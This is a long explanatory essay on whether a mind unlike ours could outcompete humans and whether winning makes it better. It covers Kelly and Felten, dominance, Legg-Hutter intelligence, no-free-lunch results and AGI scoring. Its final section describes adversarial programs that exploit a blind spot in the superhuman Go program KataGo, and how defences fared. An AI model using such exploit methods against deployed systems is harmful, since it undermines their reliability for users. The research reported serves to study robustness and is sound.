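# Must a superior intelligence resemble ours to outcompete us, and would winning make it better?

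## The argument and the terms it needs

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a machine would have to think as people do before it could surpass them. A common answer is that a machine could think differently from us in every respect and still do better than we do, and that if it does better, it is better. People tend to present this answer as a single claim, but it contains several, and evidence for one may not support the next.

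Such a machine is usually called a superintelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for an intellect that far exceeds human performance in practically every field that matters to us. An intellect could meet this definition without thinking like a human.

### Kelly's claim and Felten's reply

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked the idea in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He proposed five "heresies" against five beliefs that he thought lay behind the fear of a machine takeover. The first is that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Kelly likened the usual picture to a ladder, with small animals low down, a human genius near the top and future machines above. He saw no evidence for such a ladder even among animals, since nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse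 and an octopus on it. A squirrel remembers where several thousand acorns are, which no human could do, but it does poorly at other mental tasks.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He argued that superintelligence could exist even if Kelly were right on all five counts. A mind could work quite differently from a person's and have its own limits, yet still qualify, because "it only needs to outperform us". Felten also denied that having many dimensions of intelligence makes superintelligence a meaningless idea, since one party may be ahead on every dimension at once (theorists call this dominance). In another post, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he called himself a skeptic about the Singularity, a supposed future moment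 when technology changes too fast for anyone to follow. He thought machines would almost certainly surpass us eventually, but his reply to Kelly does not depend on an explosion of progress or on any date.

Kelly and Felten disagree less than their exchange suggests. Kelly expected machine minds to be alien and called their alienness AI's "chief asset". He denied only the narrower claim that a single machine would do everything we do, and do it better. Felten expected a long period in which machines would be better at some aspects of intelligence and people would be better at others.

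### The argument in five steps

In full, the argument runs like this:

1. A mind can reach goals by means unlike ours.
2. Whichever mind reaches more of the contested goals wins.
3. So a mind need not resemble ours to outcompete us.
4. What outcompetes us is better.
5. So a mind unlike ours can be better.

Steps 1 to 3 concern capability. One could test them, at least in principle, by watching what different minds do and who ends up with what, and people with opposite views about what is good could agree on the result. Step 4 introduces the word "better", which the first three steps don't use and which evidence about winning can't establish. If the word means only "better at winning", step 4 is true but adds nothing, and step 5 repeats step 3. If it means that the world improves when the winner takes over, step 4 is a very large claim and needs its own argument. Felten did not offer one,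 and his point about outperforming us did not require it. Kelly anticipated this move from winning to "better". He wrote that when a machine solves problems we could not solve, we want to call it smarter, though really it is different.

Step 4 can look odd outside the human case. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) considered how one might check an intelligence test for animals. They noted that if the standard were survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Hardly anyone infers from their success that bacteria are cleverer than we are, and even fewer people infer that they are better.

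The argument also has a small gap before step 3. Step 1 is that means unlike ours can reach goals. It doesn't follow that they can reach *more* of the contested goals than human means do, and whether they can may vary from contest to contest. For instance, strangeness could be a disadvantage where success depends on other people understanding what you are doing. Kelly's own doubt weakens the argument less than he supposed, because step 2 concerns only the contested goals. A rival need not be ahead at everything to take your job, only better at that job.

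### Intelligence, and three kinds of likeness

For now, intelligence can mean the ability to reach goals in varied situations. Legg and Hutter arrived at roughly this definition by collecting experts' informal definitions of human intelligence and extracting what they had in common. They wanted it to cover people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, so they didn't restrict it to particular senses, goals or hardware. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) use nearly the same definition in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, but add that the mind must reach its goals by using information. They also point out that any mind can cope with only a few situations, as human plans fail in the deep sea or in midair.

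This definition makes step 1 easy to accept, perhaps too easy. A reader commenting under Felten's post objected that if human and machine intelligence work by different mechanisms, they are two different notions, and people who proclaim the machine superior have had to "alter the rules of the game". Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, provides material for a partial answer. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, he judges such a definition by how well it serves its purpose, rather than as simply right or wrong. He then asks that "more intelligent" keep one meaning, whether we compare two people or a person with a machine. The ability to reach goals meets that requirement fairly well, because we already call people clever for what they manage to do, without examining how their brains work. But the definition doesn't settle how much each goal and each situation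 should count, and a ranking of minds could depend heavily on that.

"Like ours" has at least three meanings.

*Similarity of structure* means that two minds work alike internally, with similar parts, representations and methods. A Finn and a Korean with no common language will answer the same question in different words, but their brains produce the answers in much the same way.

*Similarity of behaviour* means that two minds do similar things in the same situation, whatever happens inside them. For example, an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, calls a photograph of a strawberry "strawberry", as you would.

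*Similarity of values* is how alike two minds are in what they are trying to bring about. A nurse and a monitoring program that both work to keep a patient alive are alike in this respect and in very few others.

A mind can resemble ours in some ways and not in others. Two candidates for the same job may think alike and behave alike in every interview, while each is working towards a result that the other is trying to prevent. Similar behaviour is also poor evidence of similar structure. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to claims about what language models reveal of the human mind, gives the example of honest students and cheaters, who can earn the same grades.

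Chilson and Schwitzgebel mark the same distinction by calling a mind "outwardly familiar" if it acts like us and "inwardly familiar" if it does so by the same mechanisms. Their main example is the image classifier, which can give a wildly wrong label to a picture that engineers have altered too slightly for any person to notice. Some critics took this as proof that such programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the interpretation of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose experiments in 2019 indicated that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. On that interpretation, the program and the person agreed about ordinary photographs for different reasons, and the altered ones revealed the difference. Similarity of behaviour always holds over some range of situations, so anyone who claims it should state the range.

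### Contests and outcompeting

A *contest* is a situation with a stated prize, rules and opponents. A party can win only in a particular contest, and a different party may win if the rules change.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine does well if it behaves enough like a person that the interrogator guesses wrong. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane, so he kept the players out of sight and allowed no practical demonstrations. One of his sample answers, given after a pause of about thirty seconds, adds 34957 and 70764 to get 105621. The correct sum is 105721. That slow, wrong answer would lose an arithmetic competition,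 but it helps the machine in the imitation game because people are slow and make mistakes. Turing noted that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his arithmetic would give him away at once.

He also raised step 1 as an objection to his own test, asking whether a machine might do something that deserves the name of thinking "but which is very different from what a man does". He called the objection very strong, but replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine *can* play the game well. That reply is fair for a machine that succeeds, but one that fails may still be a very capable mind of an unfamiliar kind.

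To *outcompete* someone is to gain share of something scarce at their expense, persistently and not by luck. Performing better is not enough. A pocket calculator outperforms every accountant at arithmetic, but accountants lose work to it only if clients were paying them for arithmetic. This distinction matters to the exchange between Kelly and Felten. Kelly opened with the question he says audiences ask him most often, whether AIs will take all our jobs and resources and leave humans extinct. That question is about outcompeting, while Felten's sentence is about outperforming. Felten's reply removes one reason for thinking the feared outcome impossible, but whether superior performance leads to a larger share still depends on what is being competed for and under what rules.

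### Aeroplanes and birds

People who defend step 1 nearly always mention aeroplanes. Russell and Norvig give the standard version in their AI textbook, writing that artificial flight succeeded once the Wright brothers and others "stopped imitating birds" and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2016) quotes this passage in order to qualify it. In a short conference paper, *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, Banerjee (2025) argues that engineers separated flight from its biological form and suggests that they can do the same with intelligence. He argues that neither AlphaGo, which found novel strategies in the board game Go, nor AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, needed human-like reasoning to perform as it does. Legg and Hutter had made a similar observation about chess, which a computer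 can largely reduce to brute-force search.

So one function can have several mechanisms, which is all step 1 requires. However, the cases that Banerjee and Legg and Hutter discuss in most detail are single tasks, and the definition of intelligence requires success across many. The slogan also oversimplifies the history. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a call for closer ties between neuroscience and AI, points out that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that some engineers still do. Its more interesting objection is that aeroplanes beat birds on speed, range and cargo, but nobody in aeronautics is aiming at "bird-level" flight. An engineer who wanted a machine to weave through dense foliage and land gently on a branch would do well to study how birds do it.

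*Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* answers this complaint with satire. It parodies people who dismiss AI because it does not match humans at everything, solemnly observing that birds flap their wings far faster than any aircraft. The joke works because passengers don't care about flapping, but it depends on readers having already decided what they want from flight. George (2019), in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, describes a comic strip with the opposite moral, in which a researcher takes no inspiration from birds, writes down a formula to score "flight", and ends up with a catapult.

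How much depends on the measure becomes plain once someone does the sums. AI Impacts (2020), a research group, compared the energy efficiency of two animals and a range of flying machines on two measures. One was mass times distance per unit of energy, which rewards carrying weight. The other was distance per unit of energy, whatever the weight. Four of the entries, with middle estimates where the group gave a range:

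| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar-powered) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

The solar aircraft leads the albatross by a factor of about fifty on the first measure, but trails the butterfly, which weighs well under a gram, by a factor of more than two hundred on the second. The ranking also depends on which entries are included. In an older version of the comparison, *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?*, the albatross ranked first on the first measure, until AI Impacts added the Zephyr in 2022. AI Impacts treats these results as weak evidence about what engineers or evolution could achieve, because the sample is small and none of the entries had efficiency as its only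 purpose.

Even so, flight is easier to measure than intelligence. Everyone accepts kilograms, metres and joules, and people disagree only about which ratio matters. For intelligence, there may be no agreed measure. Chen reviews six leading candidates (IQ scores, complex problem-solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency, and prediction), finds that none has won wide agreement, and proposes a seventh. Banerjee concedes that his own analogy may mislead because well-understood physical laws govern flight, while intelligence depends far more on goals, values and contexts.

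The comparison has another limit at step 3. Aeroplanes carry more than any bird and travel faster, but they have not outcompeted birds, because they don't use the insects, seeds and nesting sites that birds live on. They did outcompete ocean liners, which carried the same passengers on the same crossings, although a liner resembles an aeroplane no more than a bird does.

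## Ranking minds with different abilities

Kelly argues in his first heresy that because intelligence has many dimensions, nobody can sensibly call one mind smarter than another. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow, as Felten showed with a counterexample from baseball.

### Dominance

A center fielder has to run, throw, tell balls from strikes, hit accurately and hit with power. A player can be good at one of these and poor at another. Yet Felten admitted that every center fielder in the major leagues is vastly better at the job than he is. Each of them beats him at every skill, so we can rank them above him without deciding how much throwing matters relative to hitting.

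One party *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. No sensible way of combining the scores can then rank the dominated party higher. To check for dominance, we only need to rank the parties on each ability, so throwing and hitting don't have to be measured in the same unit.

The commenter on Felten's post who complained about altered rules also pointed out that we know the component skills of center fielding, and asked whether we understand intelligence equally well. This matters because dominance depends on which abilities are listed. If the list includes memory for buried acorns, people do not dominate squirrels. A longer list is more likely to include something the generally weaker party does better. So Felten's example refutes the claim that having many dimensions makes ranking impossible, but it doesn't show that any machine will dominate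 us.

Another of Kelly's premises would rule out dominance. He cited the engineering maxim "You cannot optimize every dimension" and concluded that a mind that does everything can't match specialists at their own jobs. He also observed that after two hundred years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

Kelly's maxim does not show that machines can't surpass people at everything. Trade-offs apply when a designer has fixed amounts of material, energy and time, and a machine with more of these than a brain could beat people at every task while losing to some specialist at each one. The fastest center fielder also faces trade-offs and would probably lose a sprint to an Olympic finalist, but he still outruns Felten. To rule out dominance over humans, Kelly would need to show that human abilities are already close to the limit. He did ask why we couldn't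 be at the maximum, but his own examples of the calculator and the search engine show that in at least two respects we are not. His point about industry is better evidence, although it concerns single machines. A company can own a forklift, a lathe and a lorry, and a machine mind might likewise combine specialised programs and compete as one party.

### When neither mind dominates

Suppose that a human scores 6, 6 and 6 on three abilities, each marked out of ten, and a machine scores 9, 9 and 2. Neither dominates the other, and the order depends on how one combines the scores:

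| Rule | Human (6, 6, 6) | Machine (9, 9, 2) | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 18 | 20 | Machine |
| Product | 216 | 162 | Human |
| Weakest ability | 6 | 2 | Human |

Each of the three rules has a use. If each score is the number of times in ten that a party succeeds, adding makes sense when the abilities belong to three unrelated jobs. The machine then finishes 2.0 jobs on average, compared with the human's 1.8. Multiplying the chances makes sense when the abilities are three independent steps of one job and every step must succeed. The human then finishes the job 21.6% of the time, compared with the machine's 16.2%. Ranking by the weakest ability makes sense on a production line, where the scores might be items per hour at three stations and the slowest station sets the output.

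The ranking also depends on how the abilities are weighted. The machine has the higher weighted average as long as the third ability carries less than three sevenths of the total weight. The choice of units can also change the result. If an examiner marks the third ability out of 100 instead of ten, the human's sum becomes 72 and the machine's 38. The products keep their order because the change multiplies both by ten.

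If the machine improves only at the third ability, its product overtakes the human's when that score passes about 2.7. At 6 the machine dominates, but the weakest-ability rule gives a tie until the score rises a little further. People who use different rules would therefore announce at different times that the machine had overtaken us, even though they agreed about what it can do.

So a ranking needs not only scores but also a list of abilities, a common scale, weights, and a rule for how far a strength makes up for a weakness. Kelly is right that the minds themselves don't supply these things. "Smarter" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies them, but it isn't meaningless. Two supermarkets may each sell some goods for less than the other, and a shopper with a list can still work out which is cheaper for her. When minds compete, the prize and rules of the contest often determine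 which abilities count and how much.

### A measure over all environments

Legg and Hutter proposed a measure that fixes the list, the scale, the weights and the rule together, without reference to any species. They called it universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that takes everything the agent has observed, done and received so far and gives its next action.
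- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- Σ is a sum over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*.
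- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so a 20-bit environment counts about a thousandth as much as a 10-bit one.

The weights have to differ, because infinitely many equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, the expected answer to an IQ test question that shows 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

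Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on this measure because it can do nothing outside one fairly complex environment. It scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. It is less clear where people rank. Legg and Hutter noted that much of the brain specialises in handling input from human senses, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might do about as well as we do. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the top score. It weighs up every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an exact score, because no program can compute K. Legg and Veness worked on a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

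The formula puts no limits on how an agent works inside, so an alien mind gets full credit for whatever it achieves. Legg and Hutter accepted that even a machine that merely looks up its answers in an impossibly large table would count as intelligent if it succeeded in a huge range of environments.

The weights can still decide which mind ranks higher. We can treat the three abilities above as three environments, where the human earns 0.6 in each and the machine earns 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. If the environments' shortest descriptions take 3, 4 and 5 bits respectively, the weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, and the machine wins by 0.175 to 0.131. If the machine's weakest environment takes 3 bits instead, and the other two take 4 and 5, the human wins by 0.131 to 0.109.

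The reference machine partly determines which environment has the shortest description, much as an idea that takes one word in Finnish may take a whole phrase in English. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. Legg and Hutter admitted that this could shift the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

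In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed how much a Legg-Hutter intelligence score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Hutter had himself helped devise the measure. For any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, they constructed a reference machine that gives a heavy weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. On such a machine, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, which is unbeatable on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

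The fixed number of bits offers less protection than it seems to. Leike and Hutter's rigged machine can keep AIXI following a policy whenever the policy's expected reward is above 0.001, yet ordinary programs need at most ten extra bits to run on it. Leike and Hutter called such machines unnatural, and nobody would pick one by accident, but researchers have no agreed definition of a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find one from how easily machines simulate each other, but the stable distribution his method required doesn't exist. The use of Occam's razor is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper on decisions with missing data, endorses the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity.

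The same work by Leike and Hutter shows that when the list contains every computable environment, no agent dominates another. If two agents behave differently somewhere, there is a point at which they first choose different actions. Some environment leads both agents to that point, then gives one of them the full reward forever and the other nothing. A second environment does the reverse. Each agent therefore beats the other somewhere, so even an agent that does nothing is not dominated.

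People and machines compete in a tiny part of that list. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates this with Google's self-driving car. The car's system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but passengers should still prefer it, because AIXI starts without any knowledge of our world. Even if everyone agreed on a universal ranking, we couldn't tell from it who would win a particular contest on Earth.

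### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorem, which seems to imply that all minds are equally capable. As *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) summarises it, all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible objective functions. An objective function gives each candidate solution a score. Similar theorems cover learning from data.

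For example, a learner might see the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and have to guess the third. There are eight possible strings. Whatever the first two digits are, one string continues with 0 and another with 1, so any rule is right for exactly four of the eight, whether it repeats the second digit or picks the opposite.

The result depends on counting all eight strings equally. Suppose 000 and 111 each turn up three times as often as any other string. Out of every twelve strings, on average, repeating the last digit is then right eight times, always saying 1 six times, and saying the opposite of the last digit four times. The learners haven't changed, but repeating the last digit now does best because it fits the pattern in the world.

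Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for the equality to hold over a finite set of problems. Every problem must be equally likely, and the set must be closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the values of any function in the set produces another function in the set. Shuffling the heights in a landscape, for example, would scatter them at random and could put a summit next to a seabed. Real landscapes have slopes, which a climber can use to search for the highest point. They argue that the classes of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

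Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that nearly all data sets drawn uniformly at random are highly complex, while real problems disproportionately produce simple ones. They also found that neural networks designed for one field, such as computer vision, could compress data from seemingly unrelated fields. That result counts against the strongest reading of Kelly's maxim, on which each type of problem needs its own type of mind, but it doesn't show that specialists lose their advantage. Legg and Hutter had already defended their measure of universal intelligence against the no free lunch theorem by noting that the theorem assumes equal weights for all problems, which their measure doesn't use.

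The no free lunch theorem therefore allows one mind to be better than another across most of what happens in our world, but it rules out a mind that is better in every possible world.

### Measuring against a person

When people ask whether a machine has overtaken us, they may want to know whether it can do what a human mind does or whether it can do the work that humans are paid for, and these questions can have different answers. They are rarely asking about its performance across all computable environments.

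The most detailed attempt at the first question comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built up over more than a century by studying patterns in people's test scores. One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. Each of their ten domains counts for ten points:

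| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 leads GPT-4 in seven domains and ties in three, so no choice of weights among these domains could put GPT-4 ahead. The distance from either model to the adult does depend on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that equal weights are one option among many and that the total could mislead. A system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for every domain.

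Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected to adding the scores because a high score for knowledge can then make up for a missing memory. He recalculated the scores using a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, 0 gives the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of ten scores), and −1 gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. As p approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. In the three-ability example, the machine stays ahead until p drops to about 0.41.

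GPT-5 scores 58, 16 and 0 on the three averages, and GPT-4 scores 27, 0 and 0. (Fourati's first figure for GPT-5 is one point above the total in the table.) The 16 is a geometric mean, which would be zero if any score were zero, but Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. He also considered a hypothetical successor identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% instead of 0% on memory storage. Its ordinary average would be three points higher, while its geometric mean would rise from 16 to roughly 55.

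Fourati preferred to average the scores over values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24 and GPT-4 a score of 7. He was encouraged that GPT-5's score was close to the 18% its Pro version got on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. This is weak support, because two percentages on different scales can be close by chance. His better argument is that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory. But evidence from humans can't show whether a machine's abilities depend on one another in the same way, because that depends on how similar its structure is to ours.

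A human template also gives no credit for strength above the human level. If the human in the three-ability example sets the standard, the machine's 9s count only as 6s. It gets full marks on two abilities and a third of the marks on the last, for a score of 78%, even though its plain sum is higher than the human's. It reaches 100% when its third score reaches 6, which is also where dominance begins. A full AGI Score requires a machine to match or beat a well-educated adult at everything on a list that psychologists drew up for people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise concludes that an uneven system fails because the definition requires parity across the whole profile.

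### Measuring by results

An outcome measure is based on what a machine brings about. One version is whether the machine outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a demanding version called "Replacement AI", an AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and so makes human labour obsolete. They also mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They reject that approach for their own purpose because a narrow product can earn billions, as the iPhone did, without being generally intelligent.

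The profit test is a poor measure of intelligence, but the objection to it doesn't apply to outcome measures in general. A test that covers many kinds of work would exclude the iPhone. It would still need to weight each kind of work. If the weights came from wages or prices, they would reflect what people happen to pay for, and unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, would count for nothing.

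The human template and an outcome measure can rate the same machine differently. A machine that can't hear or store memories might reread the complete record of its past work in a few seconds each morning, then design better medicines than any human team. It would get zero on the template for auditory processing and memory storage, so it couldn't score above 80%, but an outcome measure would give it full credit for the medicines. Conversely, a machine that matched an educated adult in all ten domains but cost $5,000 an hour to run would score 100% on the template and replace hardly anyone.

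Hendrycks and colleagues would call the rereading a "capability contortion", their term for using a strength to hide a weakness. Current systems do something similar when they keep a whole body of code in working memory because they can't learn it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this workaround is inefficient and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, the failures will also show up in the machine's results, which gives the criticism some force on either measure. But if an unfamiliar method keeps working efficiently enough, only the template gives grounds for marking it down.

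Human intelligence tests can also mislead when the subject isn't human. An IQ test samples a few skills, and psychologists draw wider conclusions from it because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Legg and Hutter observed that anyone using such tests assumes the subject is more than a collection of tricks for answering IQ questions. A program could be nothing more than that and still get a respectable score, while being nearly useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against this by testing many narrow abilities and recommending that evaluators reword the questions, but their tests still cover only abilities that people have.

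### Tests for any kind of mind

José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher at the Universitat Politècnica de València, wants tests that don't take humans as the standard. In an interview for a University of Cambridge article, he complained that we treat intelligence as a single thing with humans at the top, when human intelligence is one kind among many. He expects some future machines to be more powerful than people because they will have mental functions that no human has, as well as greater speed. Tests designed for people or animals are unsuitable for measuring such functions. The Turing test doesn't help either, because machines only pass or fail it, so it can't rank them against one another. In his book *The Measure of All Minds*, he argues for universal tests, which would measure the same ability in the same way in a robot, a human or an octopus.

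An early example is Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe. It looks like part of an IQ test, but a mathematical measure of complexity sets the difficulty of each question. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it interleaves two simpler sequences. Each question has one answer that is clearly simpler than the others, which makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues tried it on people and got plausible results. Legg and Hutter's main complaint was that the subject only predicts what comes next and never has to act and live with the consequences. An octopus would also need some other way of answering, so the C-Test is only a step towards what Hernández-Orallo has in mind.

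Universal tests would put each ability on a common scale, but they would not determine how much weight each ability should get. Those weights could come from what a particular job requires. Hernández-Orallo imagines using the tests to measure those requirements, whether a person or a machine does the job. An employer could then choose between the two without deciding which is more intelligent. If a job requires at least 5 on each of the three abilities in the earlier example, the human qualifies and the machine doesn't. If it requires 8, 8 and 1, only the machine qualifies.

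## How differences help and hurt in a contest

A mind that runs on a computer has advantages over a brain, even if it thinks exactly as a person does. Its owner can speed it up, copy it, merge what the copies learn and move it to a new machine when the old one breaks. It can also have weaknesses that no person has. Whether these outweigh its advantages depends on the contest.

### Speed, copies and shared learning

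In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three forms that a superior intellect could take. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Only quality superintelligence requires better thinking than a person's. A perfect simulation of someone's brain, running a thousand times faster, would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, with the same talents and blind spots as the original. It would be very hard to compete with, even though it would be very like us. So if a machine beats us through speed or numbers, its victory is little evidence that its way of thinking is superior.

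Thinking faster helps less when the work involves waiting. Suppose thinking takes nine tenths of a project's time and growing cells in a dish takes the rest. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the project only about ten times faster, because the cells would still take just as long to grow.

Geoffrey Hinton helped develop neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths, called weights, of many connections. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), he contrasted ordinary digital computing with what he called mortal computation. Engineers build digital chips to behave identically, so anyone who has saved a network's weights can restore the network on another chip. A brain can't be restored this way because its connection strengths suit its own neurons, which differ from everyone else's. When a person dies, whatever they haven't taught to somebody is lost.

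Hinton thought mortality might also bring savings. If chips didn't have to behave identically, engineers could perhaps make them far more cheaply and run them on much less power. Brains already run on very little power. Whittle and Salvado (2023), writing for Australia's science agency CSIRO, quote his remark that humans can imagine the future "on a cup of coffee and a slice of toast".

They also quote him on how people and networks share knowledge differently. A person who learns something can't send anyone a copy of it, but 10,000 networks could each have their own experiences and share what they learned at once. In a common version of this method, every copy starts with the same weights, works through its own data and calculates a small change to each weight. A program then averages the changes and applies the average to all the copies.

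A weight update can carry far more information than a sentence. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit of information per letter, so a 100-letter sentence carries about 100 bits. An update to a network with a billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 16 billion bits, as many as 160 million such sentences. This rough calculation compares capacity, not usefulness. Many of the bits in an update may hardly matter, while a sentence such as "wash your hands before delivering a baby" can pass on a discovery that took decades.

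Merging weights works only between networks with the same structure, because each weight must do the same job in every copy. Networks with different designs have to learn from each other's answers, much as people do. The machines that gain most from pooling what they learn are therefore very similar to each other, whether or not they resemble us. This similarity is also a weakness, because identical copies make identical mistakes.

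### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo that ordinary games did not reveal.

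A second program, the adversary, trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could look up how that copy would respond in any position but had no access to the copy's weights. The adversary learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, so KataGo chose each move without exploring what might follow. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a rematch. So they trained another adversary against the patched program.

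The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects its mistake only one move before the capture. Looking further ahead helps surprisingly little. A visit is roughly one step the program explores before choosing a move. Wang and colleagues estimated that with 4,096 visits per move KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

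The adversary is not good at Go. Amateurs beat it easily, and *Human games* includes a novice's win over the passing adversary by more than 250 points. But the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, as in rock-paper-scissors. These players can't be ranked by strength even at a single game, let alone across many abilities.

People can use the ring trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, which the weaker player places before the game begins. Wang and colleagues note that a human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. In *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024), several of the same researchers write that "human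 amateurs" can use the trick.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary failed to win any of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One was an arms race in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its judgement from small neighbouring patches of the board, with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly. The researchers trained new attackers against each defended program. With 65,536 visits per move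 for the defender, the attackers won this often:

| Defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions in training, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo with ring positions in training, May 2024 | 56% |
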